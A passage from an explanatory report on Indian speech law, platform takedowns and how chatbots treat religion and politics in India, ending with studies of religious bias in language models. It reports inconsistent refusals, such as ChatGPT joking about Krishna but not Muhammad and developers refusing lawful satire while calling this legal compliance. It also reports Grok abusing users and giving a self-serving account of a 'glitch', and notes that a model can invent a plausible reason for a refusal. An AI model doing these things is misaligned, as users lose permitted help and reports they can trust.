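The researchers had made the pictures with the AI tools DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which readily produced images of temples and mosques on fire. Such an image could illustrate a novel, so generating it was not necessarily a mistake. The advertisement became incitement when the researchers added the words. A model that writes a caption without access to the picture can also contribute to incitement.

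### Blocked accounts and edited dramas

In the winter of 2020–21, farmers camped outside Delhi to protest against new agricultural laws. Many were Sikhs from Punjab, and the government accused some of their online supporters of promoting Sikh separatism. On 1 February 2021, Twitter hid more than 250 accounts from users in India. The information technology ministry had objected to accounts using a hashtag that accused Prime Minister Narendra Modi of planning a genocide of farmers.

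One of the hidden accounts belonged to The Caravan, a politics and culture magazine. Its executive editor, Vinod Jose, found only a notice that Twitter had withheld the account "in response to a legal demand", according to Michigan Public (2021). Twitter restored the accounts about six hours later, as Global Voices' *Indian farmers' protests* (2021) reports. The government then threatened legal action.

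By 10 February the ministry had ordered Twitter to block 1,178 accounts. Twitter blocked hundreds of them within India but left up those of journalists, news organisations, activists and politicians. Scroll.in reports that Twitter said it did not believe the orders were "consistent with Indian law". This was braver than full compliance, but it protected a well-known journalist more than an unknown farmer with the same opinions.

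A genocide accusation without evidence can inflame people, so the government had some reason to worry about the hashtag. But blocking an account hides everything on it, including years of ordinary reporting. Such orders were common. According to a minister's written answer in the Rajya Sabha (2023), the upper house of parliament, the government ordered 3,750 Twitter web addresses blocked between August 2020 and December 2021.

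In January 2023 the BBC broadcast the first part of *India: The Modi Question*, a documentary about Modi's conduct during the 2002 violence in Gujarat. The BBC did not show it in India, but Indians shared copies online. The government called the film propaganda and used emergency powers to order YouTube and Twitter (now X) to block links to it, and both complied. In April Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, told the BBC he would obey the law rather than see his staff go to prison. The courts had left open the question of Modi's political responsibility for the violence, and it is a legitimate subject for a documentary.

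The orders increased during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. X said the government had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts in India or face fines and the imprisonment of local employees. X complied but objected publicly that most of the orders did not identify which posts had broken the law. In the same week, Meta blocked Indian users from seeing @Muslim, an Instagram news account with more than six million followers, citing a legal request.

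People who want platforms to remove more content have had less success in court. On 23 September 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear a petition asking it to order the government and platforms to find and remove content that might incite communal disharmony. Chief Justice Surya Kant told the petitioner to approach the authorities instead, according to PTI's *SC Dismisses Plea Seeking Removal Of Communal, ‘Anti-Judiciary’ Online Content* (2026). Most such decisions therefore remain with officials and companies.

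Streaming services have given in to complaints as well as orders. Amazon released *Tandav*, a political drama, in January 2021. In an early scene, a student playing the god Shiva on stage jokes about the god Ram's popularity on social media. BJP politicians complained, and police in several states opened cases against the makers and Aparna Purohit, who ran Amazon's original programming in India. The makers apologised and cut scenes within a week of the release.

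The cases continued after the cuts. The Supreme Court refused to protect the accused from arrest that month, and in February the Allahabad High Court denied Purohit anticipatory bail. In March the Supreme Court protected Purohit from arrest, shortly after Amazon issued its own apology.

In January 2024, Netflix withdrew *Annapoorani*, a Tamil film about a Brahmin woman who becomes a chef and cooks meat. The national film board had certified the film for cinemas, and no court had ruled it unlawful. Hindu nationalists objected to a scene in which a Muslim friend tells the heroine that Ram ate meat, and one of them complained to the Mumbai police. Zee, a co-producer, apologised to a Hindu nationalist organisation. Many scholars read passages of the Sanskrit Ramayana as describing Ram eating meat, though many devout Hindus reject that reading.

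The streaming cases are a better guide to chatbots than the Twitter cases, because Amazon commissioned the words that gave offence. A developer whose model writes a joke about Shiva also helped produce it, and may have employees in India whom police could question. Such a developer might tighten the model's rules without being ordered to. A student who asks whether Ram ate meat would then get a vague reply about respecting all beliefs, when the student needed to know which verses people argue over and how they read them.

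If a government makes a demand, the developer would have to change how the model answers, perhaps by stopping it from discussing the BBC documentary with users in India, because there is no single post to take down. This change would reach further than a blocked link, since it would affect every question on the subject. Users would not get a notice like the one on The Caravan's account.

### Rules and reasons that users could not see

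In late October 2020, a member of a public Facebook group for Indian Muslims posted a picture of an armoured man from a Turkish television series, with a sheathed sword. The Hindi caption said that if a *kafir*, or unbeliever, spoke against the Prophet, the sword should come out. Its hashtags called French President Emmanuel Macron the devil and urged a boycott of French goods. Macron had defended the right to publish cartoons of the Prophet after an Islamist murdered a French teacher who had shown some in class.

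Two users reported the post, and Facebook left it up. An outside group that advised Facebook on local conditions then warned that the post could contribute to violence, and the company's local policy team agreed. Facebook removed the post as a veiled threat and asked the Oversight Board to review the decision.

In *Protest in India against France*, decided in February 2021, a majority of a five-member Oversight Board panel ordered the post restored, subject to the user's consent. The majority read the post mainly as a call for a boycott. They thought violence unlikely because "unbelievers" was a broad target, the post named no time or place, and the user had no evident influence over others. Protests in India against Macron had reportedly been peaceful. The minority thought that recent beheadings in France made a threat over blasphemy realistic, and that Facebook should not have to wait until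 violence was imminent.

A later murder supports the minority's worry. In June 2022 two Muslim men in Udaipur, Rajasthan, killed Kanhaiya Lal, a Hindu tailor, after a post in his name supported a BJP spokeswoman's remarks about the Prophet. The murder suggests that peaceful street protests were poor evidence about what a lone attacker might do, though it does not prove that the 2020 meme was dangerous.

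The majority had a better case against Facebook's reasoning. Facebook had justified extra caution partly by citing attacks on Muslims, such as the mosque massacre in Christchurch, New Zealand, and the chance that Muslims might retaliate. Under that reasoning, Muslims would have less freedom to post angrily as violence against them increased.

A chatbot developer does not have to choose between those two positions. Deleting the meme silences someone who has already spoken, but a user whose chatbot declines to write the caption can still type it. The model could reasonably write the boycott appeal and leave out the line about the sword. It should treat a Hindu user who asks for a similar line about a trident the same way. It should also translate or explain the original caption for a reader who wants to understand it.

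All the Board's members agreed that moderators need context to recognise a veiled threat. Facebook mentioned the need for "additional context" in its published rule but did not explain what that meant, and it applied secret criteria. The Board asked Facebook to publish these criteria. In the Punjabi case, Facebook also declined to give specific answers about whether Indian authorities had asked it to restrict posts on the farmers' protests.

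The Board has also accepted a much blunter rule in an emergency. In April 2023 a user posted a video of communal violence in the eastern state of Odisha. Meta removed the post and every identical video, whatever the caption. The Oversight Board's *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2024) upheld the removal, and a majority accepted the blanket ban because violence was continuing and tensions were high. But the Board also urged Meta to ensure its rules allow people to share threats in order to condemn them or warn others. A chatbot that applied such a ban permanently would refuse to translate a hateful post for a fact-checker as well as for an agitator who wants to spread it.

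Meta disclosed even less about its own performance. In late 2019 it commissioned Foley Hoag, an American law firm, to assess its effect on human rights in India. The firm interviewed 40 activists, academics and journalists and surveyed more than 2,000 people. In July 2022 Meta published a four-page summary, in which it said the firm had made recommendations but not what they were. Meta also wrote that activists had alleged bias in moderation and that the assessors "did not assess or reach conclusions about whether such bias existed".

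This left the main allegation of 2020 unexamined. TIME reported that Ritumbra Manuvie, a legal scholar whom the firm had interviewed, called the summary a "cover up". Manuvie's foundation had flagged more than 600 pages to Facebook as hateful, and said the company had removed 16. Meta told Human Rights Watch that it had no plans to publish more than the summary (*Meta and Hate Speech in India*, 2022).

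Meta said in its defence that it had to balance publication against "legitimate security concerns", according to a later version of the TIME article. Some caution was reasonable because the people interviewed could face reprisals, but Meta could have removed identifying details and still listed the recommendations. That April, it had published the full assessment of its plans for encrypted messaging.

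Developers who publish their specs are already more open than Facebook was about its criteria for veiled threats. But Facebook also had public rules, and the problem was how staff applied them. A chatbot developer can similarly publish a sensible rule about religion and add a stricter filter that users don't know about. If a user asks why the model refused, the model can always generate a plausible explanation, which may have nothing to do with the filter.

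In the Punjabi case, the Board recommended that Facebook publish its error rates for each rule by country and language. A chatbot developer could publish its rates of wrongful refusal the same way, so that a Punjabi speaker could find out whether the model wrongly refuses requests more often in Punjabi than in English.

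## Which Indian legal duties reach a chatbot's answers?

India has no statute on what a chatbot may write about religion, so developers must infer their duties from a criminal code written for human speakers and an internet law written for services that carry other people's words. A user who publishes a malicious insult to religion can go to prison even if a chatbot drafted it. The developer's liability is less certain, because no court seems to have settled whether a service that composes text gets the legal protection that platforms have.

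### Who meant the insult?

Suppose a chatbot writes a passage about the Prophet that would break section 299 of the BNS if a person had written it maliciously. The section requires malice, so a prosecutor has to find a person who had it. The model cannot be that person, because the BNS counts companies as persons but not software, and no Indian law is known to attribute intentions to a program.

The user is the most likely defendant. If a user asks for the passage in order to wound Muslims and then posts it, a court can treat the chatbot as a writing tool. The saved conversation may also contain the proof of malice that prosecutors usually lack, such as a request to make the passage as hurtful as possible. A user who asked an innocent question and deleted the reply acted without malice and showed the passage to no one. Someone who posts a screenshot to complain about the chatbot repeats the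 insult without malice and should be acquitted, though the police might still open a case.

An operator's standing instructions to its chatbot can also show intention. A website that tells its chatbot to ridicule Christians in every answer is in much the same position as the editor of a malicious pamphlet, but a homework service whose chatbot produces one nasty paragraph is not. Indian law also punishes people who help with a crime, but only if they help intentionally.

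The developer is harder to convict. In *Iridium India Telecom v. Motorola* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a company can commit a crime that requires intent, because the intentions of the people who direct it count as its own. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that those people wanted to outrage believers, not just that they released a model that sometimes outrages them. In *Sunil Bharti Mittal v. CBI* (2015), the court refused to apply this reasoning in reverse and treat executives as guilty because their company was. That ruling would help a developer's Indian staff at trial, but the police could still question them first, as they questioned Amazon's Aparna Purohit.

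It is unclear whether section 295A would apply to a developer that ignored a thousand complaints that its model insults one religion. The 1957 ruling on the section excluded careless insults, and indifference is not the same as malice. But a judge could infer intention if the developer ignored the complaints for long enough, and no Indian ruling on a chatbot appears to have settled this.

False reports may be a bigger legal risk than rude jokes, because section 353(2) does not mention malice. For example, a model might invent a report that Muslims attacked a Hindu procession. The 1997 Kaloo ruling required a guilty intention under the older version of this offence, so an honest error should not be enough to convict. But the section's good-faith exception does not fit this case well, because nobody at the company had seen the report, so nobody had grounds to believe it.

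### Does safe harbour cover text that the service wrote?

Safe harbour protects a service from liability for what its users post, provided the service meets certain conditions. In India, section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) gives this protection to intermediaries, which handle electronic records on behalf of other people. An intermediary that does more than provide access must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify its contents. It must also observe "due diligence", which the government defines in its IT Rules.

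Under section 79(3)(b), an intermediary can lose its protection if it learns of unlawful material and fails to remove it quickly. The Supreme Court narrowed this provision in *Shreya Singhal* (2015), holding that a complaint from an offended user does not give an intermediary the required knowledge. An intermediary must act only on a court order or a government notification, and the material must fall within the grounds in Article 19(2). The judges worried that companies would otherwise have to assess millions of complaints themselves.

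A chatbot meets some of these conditions better than others. The user starts the exchange and receives the reply. But the model chooses the words, which looks very much like selecting the contents, and even a translation modifies what the user supplied. A developer could argue that its software only processes the user's request, as a search engine does. This argument is more persuasive when the chatbot quotes a web page than when it writes an original sermon. One product could therefore have safe harbour for some functions but not others.

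The government has not settled whether chatbots count as intermediaries. In July 2026 a member of Parliament asked about this, and whether the government would distinguish services that help people find content from services that generate it. The junior minister Jitin Prasada replied that the answer depends on "the nature of the service provided" and its functions, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). That is a fair description of the statute, but a developer can't use it to predict whether a chatbot will count as an intermediary.

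Indian officials have recently taken a narrow view of which companies deserve protection as intermediaries. Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) reports that the government challenged Meta's status over advertisements, which other people write. A chatbot company has a weaker claim to that protection than Meta because its own model writes the text.

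Even if a developer lost safe harbour, the prosecution would still have to prove every element of an offence, including malice under section 299. Threatening a developer with that loss would also be odd if its chatbot is not an intermediary, because the developer would never have had the protection. Most of the duties in the IT Rules would not apply to such a chatbot either.

### Blocking orders and takedown notices

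Section 69A of the IT Act lets the national government order an intermediary to block information from the public. The permitted grounds include public order and the security of the state, but not decency, morality or hurt religious feelings. Officials must record their reasons, a committee reviews the request, and the author should get a hearing if officials can identify and reach them. *Shreya Singhal* upheld the section largely because of these safeguards. In an emergency, officials can block the information before the committee reviews the request. An intermediary's staff can face up to seven years in prison for disobeying an order.

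A private answer to one user is hardly information available to the public, so section 69A seems poorly suited to removing it. The government could instead block an entire service, as it did in June 2020 when it used the section to ban TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps.

Notices under section 79(3)(b) are easier to send and cover more subjects, including material that breaks the criminal law on religious offence. A platform that doesn't comply risks losing safe harbour, but the notice itself carries no prison term. Many notices go through Sahyog, a portal set up by a Home Ministry body (Hindustan Times, *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained*, 2026). Since November 2025, each notice has had to come from a senior officer, state its legal basis and show where the material is, usually with a web address. The government says on its Digital India site that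 these changes make removal "transparent, proportionate and accountable".

A notice to stop a model from generating jokes about Ganesha would stretch the rule well beyond its wording, because a model's tendency to write something, unlike a shared conversation, has no web address.

### X's case against Sahyog

X asked the Karnataka High Court to rule that officials can order removals only under section 69A. According to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*, the government replied that Sahyog merely helps agencies and companies work together against unlawful content. Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the petition on 24 September 2025. As Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey explain in *Due Diligence over Due Process?*, he held that the rule behind the notices is a valid part of an intermediary's due diligence. He also held that X could not rely on Article 19, which protects citizens,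 not foreign companies.

Bose (2025) reports in *US jurisprudence cannot be transplanted into Indian soil* that Nagaprasanna cautioned against relying too heavily on the 2015 ruling in *Shreya Singhal* and said that American thinking on free speech "cannot be transplanted" into Indian law. Nagaprasanna considered the ruling tied to an older set of rules. This is unconvincing, because the Supreme Court was also interpreting section 79 itself, which Parliament has not changed since. The Leaflet column *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* accused the judge of "paying lip service to Article 19's limits".

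But *Shreya Singhal* does not clearly favour X either. X can fairly argue that officials have little reason to follow the section 69A procedure if a notice achieves the same result with less trouble. The government can answer that the 2015 judges expected its agencies to notify intermediaries of unlawful material, since they mentioned such notifications alongside court orders.

X appealed in November 2025 (Plumber, 2025, *X Corp Moves Karnataka High Court In Appeal Against Ruling*). On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court halted that appeal and three related cases, including one brought by the comedian Kunal Kamra (Bar and Bench, *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). The Bombay High Court then adjourned Kamra's case indefinitely (Free Press Journal, *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*). The government wants the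 Supreme Court to hear all four cases and decide whether section 79(3)(b) is constitutional.

The stay left Nagaprasanna's ruling in place. In August, X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction to join the Sahyog portal (LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026)). Foreign AI developers would face the same difficulty as X in relying on Article 19, which protects only citizens, but an Indian user who wanted to read the blocked material could bring a case.

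### The February 2026 rules on synthetic content

New IT Rules that took effect on 20 February 2026 cover artificial audio, images and video that look or sound real and that people would probably mistake for a real person or event. According to JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), the October 2025 draft was not limited to audio, images and video. The final definition leaves out most written answers, unless they create a false document or false electronic record.

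A cartoon of Ganesha at a tax office and a written verse about him therefore need no label. A realistic video of a living cleric insulting the Prophet is banned outright if it is likely to deceive people about what the cleric said. A lifelike picture of a riot might be lawful as an illustration for a novel but unlawful as fake news. Audio of a chatbot reading its verse in a convincingly human voice might also meet the definition, even though the same words on a screen do not.

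Intermediaries that offer tools for making such content must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making unlawful versions. They must label lawful versions prominently and attach permanent data about their origin, as far as this is technically feasible. The ministry dropped a draft requirement that the label cover at least a tenth of the picture. The rules treat at least some companies with generative tools as intermediaries, which is hard to reconcile with the doubts about whether those companies qualify for safe harbour.

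The rules also cut the time for complying with certain official takedown directions from 36 hours to three, and this deadline is not limited to synthetic content. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* notes that intermediaries' older duties still apply to unlawful text. One is to make reasonable efforts to stop users from posting material that promotes enmity between religious groups with the intent to incite violence. This duty is narrower than section 299 because an insult alone does not breach it, but a separate item on the same list covers anything that breaks an existing law.

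Three hours is enough time to take down a shared page, but far too little to retrain a model or test a careful change in its behaviour. A company that believed the deadline applied to its chatbot would probably add a crude filter on a name or topic.

### Advice that companies may treat as law

India's information technology ministry (MeitY) issued an advisory on AI models in March 2024, days after Google's Gemini chatbot angered the government with an answer about Prime Minister Modi. The ministry told companies to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to Indian users, and to report back within 15 days. Two weeks later it issued a revised version that dropped both demands and let companies release such models if they warned users that the output might be unreliable. The revision kept an instruction that models should not permit bias or threaten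 the integrity of elections.

The IT Act contains no system for licensing AI models, so the first version required more than the ministry clearly had the power to enforce. But a developer that depends on officials' goodwill may comply without challenging it in court.

The government's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, are milder. They are voluntary and recommend relying mainly on existing laws instead of a separate AI statute. They also note that the definition of an intermediary fits generative systems poorly, and say that section 79 probably does not protect many of these systems. The guidelines propose clarifying the law, but Prasada's answer eight months later did not clarify it.

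The ministry has tried to give its advice legal force. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026) contains a draft rule that would make compliance with the ministry's advisories and guidelines part of due diligence under section 79. Each advisory or guideline would have to be in writing, state its legal basis and be consistent with the IT Act. An intermediary that ignored an advisory could lose its safe harbour, so the ministry understates the change when it calls it "clarificatory and procedural". In August an official said the ministry might bring in this rule before the other proposals, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

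The ministry has continued to issue advisories. During protests in October 2026, it urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content and to add labels and context (Hindustan Times, *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests*, 2026). Some official pressure favours users. The Punjab and Haryana High Court held that authorities who order a takedown must also inform the user (Bar and Bench, *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*). In December, the ministry advised platforms to share takedown notices with the people affected, but this does not cover orders under section 69A (Hindustan Times, *Tell users about takedown notices*, 2026).

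### Can an Indian court order removal worldwide?

Swami Ramdev, a yoga teacher and businessman, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter over videos that repeated allegations from a book about him. A judge had barred the book's publication until the publisher removed the disputed passages. The companies were willing to block the videos in India but not elsewhere.

In *Swami Ramdev v. Facebook* (2019), a single judge of the Delhi High Court ordered Facebook and other platforms to remove the disputed material worldwide if users had uploaded it from India. The platforms only had to block access from India to material uploaded abroad. The judge reasoned that section 79 of the Information Technology Act requires removal from the "computer resource" that holds the material, which can include a company's whole global network. Facebook appealed.

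The case was about defamation, and a court might be more reluctant to apply India's law on religious insult to readers in countries that have no such law. If a user in Delhi posts a chatbot's verse on Facebook, the ruling would support an order for Facebook to delete it everywhere. The ruling's implications for the chatbot's developer are much less clear. The user typed the request in Delhi, but a server in another country may have written the answer, and nobody uploaded it. An order to stop the model from giving similar answers anywhere would also affect people who had never heard of the dispute.

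### Where the law stops and caution begins

Companies comply with most official requests, including those they dislike. X received 29,118 removal requests from the Indian government in the first half of 2025 and complied with 26,641, about 91 per cent, according to BOOM's *X Corp Appeals Karnataka HC Again, Cites 91% Compliance Rate*. Surya and Usmani's *Blocked, never told why* reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, compared with 28,000 a year earlier. The three-hour deadline began during that period and may have contributed to the increase, but the totals cover every kind of content and do not show how many of the requests were lawful.

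A developer has more freedom than readers might infer from those figures. It must obey a valid court order or a blocking order that applies to its service. It can refuse a notice under section 79 and defend the material in court, but it then risks losing any safe harbour it has. An advisory by itself carries no penalty, and a phone call from a minister's office has even less legal weight.

None of these instruments contains a general ban on satire about gods or essays critical of scripture. A developer may still refuse to write them because it fears for its employees or its access to its largest market. Those concerns are real, but they are not legal duties, and a spec that called such a refusal "compliance with Indian law" would mislead the user who asked for the verse about Ganesha.

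## How do chatbots handle Indian religion and politics now?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, language models still treated religions differently, though the pattern depended on the model, the language and the task. Chatbots had already caused three public rows in India, over jokes about gods, a question about the prime minister, and a chatbot that swore in Hindi. The rows began with screenshots, which cannot show how often a model gives a particular answer. Most of the tests used English prompts or small open models, so they are an imperfect guide to what Indian users get today.

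### Jokes about Krishna but not about Muhammad

In January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's release, Twitter users posted its answers to requests for jokes about religious figures. ChatGPT wrote one about the Hindu god Krishna. Asked for one about Jesus or Muhammad, it replied that it was "not programmed to make jokes about religious figures". Jagannathan (2023), in *Does ChatGPT Have Anti-Hindu Bias?*, thought the Krishna joke fairly harmless but objected to the difference in treatment, and suggested that American coders, and the data they used, took no account of Hindu feelings. DNA's *Why Artificial Intelligence tech Chat GPT has been labeled as anti-Hindu* alleged that "a big conspiracy is being hatched against the Hindu religion".

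*Via Jokes, ChatGPT Chooses Which Religious Traditions and Figures Deserve Respect*, an article in Religion Dispatches, describes a wider test its writer ran after receiving a complaint from a Hindu. ChatGPT joked about Krishna, Vishnu and Shiva, and refused to joke about Jesus, Allah and Muhammad. But it also joked about the Buddha, Zeus, the African trickster god Anansi and Fatima, a revered figure in Islam. It refused to joke about Ramakrishna, a nineteenth-century Hindu mystic, saying he was a religious figure.

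The complaint about unequal treatment was therefore correct, but the results do not fit a conspiracy against Hindus. The writer guessed that ChatGPT was treating Hindu gods as mythological figures, like Zeus. If so, a rule protecting "religious figures" would protect only those the model classed as religious, and a developer who wrote the rule with Jesus in mind might not notice that it left out Hindu gods.

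In February 2023 OpenAI acknowledged in general terms that ChatGPT refused some requests it should accept and accepted some it should refuse. It promised to reduce bias and let users customise the chatbot's behaviour, according to Fortune (2023).

The same dispute arose over Meta's chatbot in July 2024, after it wrote jokes about Ram and Vishnu. Some users said it would not joke about Muhammad, while others posted screenshots of it doing so. Pahwa (2024), in *About offensive AI outputs*, tested the chatbot and got jokes on some attempts and refusals on others, though it refused when asked for disrespectful jokes. A model's answers can vary between attempts, so contradictory screenshots can both be genuine.

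### Gemini on whether Modi is a fascist

In February 2024 a journalist posted a screenshot of a question to Google's Gemini about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". As grounds, it listed the BJP's Hindu nationalism, its suppression of critics and "its use of violence against religious minorities".

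Gemini gave no clear answer to a similar question about Donald Trump. The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* names Xi Jinping as the third leader in the comparison, while Deccan Herald (2024) and Aaj News' *India hints at action after Google’s Gemini calls Modi a fascist* name Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The Aaj News article also notes that the answer about Modi was the longest of the three.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior information technology minister, wrote on X that Gemini's answer about Prime Minister Modi violated the IT Rules and several provisions of the criminal code. Google replied that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics, and said it had worked quickly to address the problem. Chandrasekhar later disclosed that Google had apologised to the government, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologizes For AI Misstep, Admits Gemini's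 Unreliability On PM Modi Query* (2024). The ministry issued its March 2024 advisory within days of the dispute, and Google soon limited the election questions that Gemini would answer in India.

The first sentence of Gemini's answer was defensible because it attributed the accusation. But the explanation treated the party's use of violence as an established fact, when readers needed to know who alleged it and what the courts had found. The difference between Gemini's answers about Modi and Trump was also a fault. Google could have corrected both faults by giving attributed answers about every leader. Limiting election questions made Gemini less useful to voters, although it also reduced the risk of offending a minister.

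### Grok's replies in Hindi

The row over Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, began in March 2025 when a user complained that it was slow to reply and jokingly added an expletive (Aryan, 2025, *When AI chatbots talk up a storm in India*). Grok's reply in Hindi was full of abuse, and other users began provoking it with questions about politics.

Some of the answers were as blunt as the swearing. DW quotes one that accused those in power of pushing "Hindu majoritarianism" and wanting to turn India into a "one-party, one-ideology state". Asked whether Hinduism was under threat in India, Grok called the idea "pure noise from the paranoid" and noted that Hindus made up 79.8 per cent of the population. The figure is correct, but it does not prove that nobody has grounds for fear, and calling people paranoid insults them and does not address their concern. Waghre (2025), in *X in India*, writes that Grok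 became a focal point of Indian politics because its replies seemed to dispute right-wing narratives.

The Week's *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses* (2025) cites unnamed officials as saying that the ministry was asking X why Grok had used abusive language and that the company was engaging with them. Inc42's *Centre Seeks Clarification From X On Responses Of Its Chatbot Grok* (2025) relays a television report that the government had also asked X what data Grok was trained on. But The Wire reported that officials had sent no formal notice and were still trying to work out whether the user, xAI or X was responsible for the replies.

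Grok posted its own account, attributing a "brief glitch" to the government's questions, but a chatbot's explanation of itself is poor evidence of what happened inside the company.

### Who may joke about whom?

The largest recent test of joke-writing, *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026), covered jokes about people rather than gods. It asked five models for jokes told by a member of one group about another, then swapped the groups. It used 80 request templates, ranging from friendly to openly malicious, and 33 identities, including Hindu, Muslim, Christian, Jewish and atheist. GPT-4o judged whether each model had supplied the joke, and a human annotator agreed with it on about 97 per cent of a sample of 1,540 answers.

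On average, four of the models refused 73 per cent of requests for a Christian's joke about Muslims and 60 per cent of requests for a Muslim's joke about Christians. The largest religious gap involved atheists and Jews. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused atheists' jokes about Jews 31 percentage points more often than Jews' jokes about atheists, while the gap for Grok 4 was 4 points. Many of the requests were for cruel jokes, so a high refusal rate is not a fault in itself, but it is harder to justify refusing jokes in one direction more often than in the other.

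Kim and colleagues conclude that models have learned a ranking of social privilege and are stricter when a more privileged group mocks a less privileged one. Such a ranking may not suit India, where Christians are a much smaller minority than Muslims. Hindus are a small minority in the United States but a large majority in India, so a model that learned its ranking from American text could misjudge which group has more power.

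The models were also more willing to write a joke when the request said that the teller belonged to the group:

| Model | Change in refusals for a Hindu's joke about Hindus | Change in refusals for a Muslim's joke about Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −40 points | −36 points |
| GPT-4o | −14 points | −19 points |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | −30 points | −25 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −30 points | −26 points |
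| Grok 4 | −9 points | −4 points |

Chance could explain both of Grok's changes and GPT-4o's change for Hindus; the other changes were clear. This leniency would help a reformer who wants to tease their own community, but anyone can claim to be a member. The test also doesn't resolve the 2023 complaint, because a joke about Muslims is a different request from a joke about Muhammad.

### Violence, virtue and conversion

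The best-known measurement of religious bias is now mainly of historical interest. In 2021 Abid and colleagues found that GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, mentioned violence in 66 per cent of its completions of a prompt about Muslims, compared with 5 to 15 per cent for other religious groups. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, report that a 2022 follow-up still found bias in response to common Muslim names, even after training had corrected more explicit bias.

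Later models still associate Islam with violence to some extent. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that again found models linking Islam with violence and terrorism, and another that found Islam often in negative contexts and Hinduism in positive ones. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, an audit of caste and religion in GPT-4 Turbo by Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, found that the model overrepresented Hinduism in its stories about life events in India.

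These findings measure stereotypes rather than willingness to joke about a religion, so they don't necessarily contradict the claim that chatbots are anti-Hindu. A model can joke about Krishna, refuse to joke about Muhammad, and still write more favourably about Hindus than about Muslims. A developer that responded to the 2023 complaint by applying the same rules to jokes about both religions would leave the stereotypes unchanged.

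Israelsen and colleagues tested how chatbots advise people who are thinking of changing religion, a bitter political subject in India, where several states restrict conversion by law. They told 20 models that a user had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. They covered every possible switch among 14 religious or non-religious identities, which gave 182 ordered pairs and 3,640 answers. GPT 5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement). Six people scored 28 of the answers, and their ratings mostly agreed with GPT 5.4's.

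For each religion, the researchers compared the average score for joining with the average score for leaving. Every model favoured some religions over others. On average, the models most favoured Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and least favoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. Hindus and Muslims were close to even, but averages can hide opposite leanings. Buddhism, for example, also looked even because some models favoured it and others disfavoured it.

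A model's wording can encourage or discourage conversion without openly recommending anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro told a Hindu that becoming a Bahá'í was "a harmonious spiritual evolution". Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism that "many people romanticize Buddhism". Israelsen and colleagues do not call every such difference bias, because some religions demand more of converts than others, or do not seek converts. But this cannot explain why different models favour different religions. The researchers suspect that a large part of the cause is the training developers do after a model has learned to predict text.

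### Does the bias change with the language?

Several Indian benchmarks adapt an American test called BBQ, which gives a model a short passage and asks a question that the passage does not answer. A passage might say that a Hindu and a Muslim were near a shop when someone robbed it, and then ask who the thief was. The right answer is that nobody can tell. If a model names the Muslim more often than the Hindu, it is relying on a stereotype.

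*BharatBBQ* (2025) applies this method to 13 kinds of identity, including religion, caste, and religion combined with gender. It has more than 49,000 items in each of eight languages: English, Hindi, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Bengali, Odia and Assamese. Five families of open models showed significantly more bias in the Indian languages than in English.

*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. Kumar translated 362 English test items into seven languages and measured whether ten small open models assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to its alternative. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, the average score fell from 0.536 in English to 0.506 in Hindi. The drop was statistically reliable for eight of the ten models.

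But Kumar warns against concluding from this that the models are less biased in Hindi. Kumar also reworded the English items, mostly by translating them into another language and back, to see how much scores change when the language stays the same. A model's preference on an English item predicted its preference on the reworded version much better than on the Hindi translation. Rewording a Hindi item barely changed the preference. The models therefore had stable preferences in Hindi, which often differed from their English ones and could cancel out in an average.

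Both results can be right, because *BharatBBQ* asked questions using Indian social categories, while Kumar compared the likelihood of sentences from mostly American material. A higher score in Hindi may also reflect guessing by a model that misunderstood the passage. Neither study measures what a commercial chatbot would do if a user asked it in Hindi for a speech about Muslims.

Vocabulary is a further difficulty in smaller languages. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested five language models on stereotypes about groups in Goa, in English and Konkani. In English, all five favoured caste stereotypes, choosing them in 53.5 to 67.3 per cent of cases, though the result was statistically significant for only three. In Konkani, three models trained on Indian languages showed little or no such preference. One likely reason is that Konkani speakers use local caste names, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin, which the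 models may not have learned to connect with the stereotypes. These are older models that fill in text and do not hold conversations, but a chatbot that doesn't recognise a local caste name could also fail to recognise an insult that uses it.

Christopher (2025), in *OpenAI è molto popolare in India*, reported caste bias in commercial products too, in both ChatGPT and OpenAI's video generator Sora. The ChatGPT model was GPT-5, according to an excerpt of the investigation reposted in *OpenAI models in India are steeped in caste bias*.

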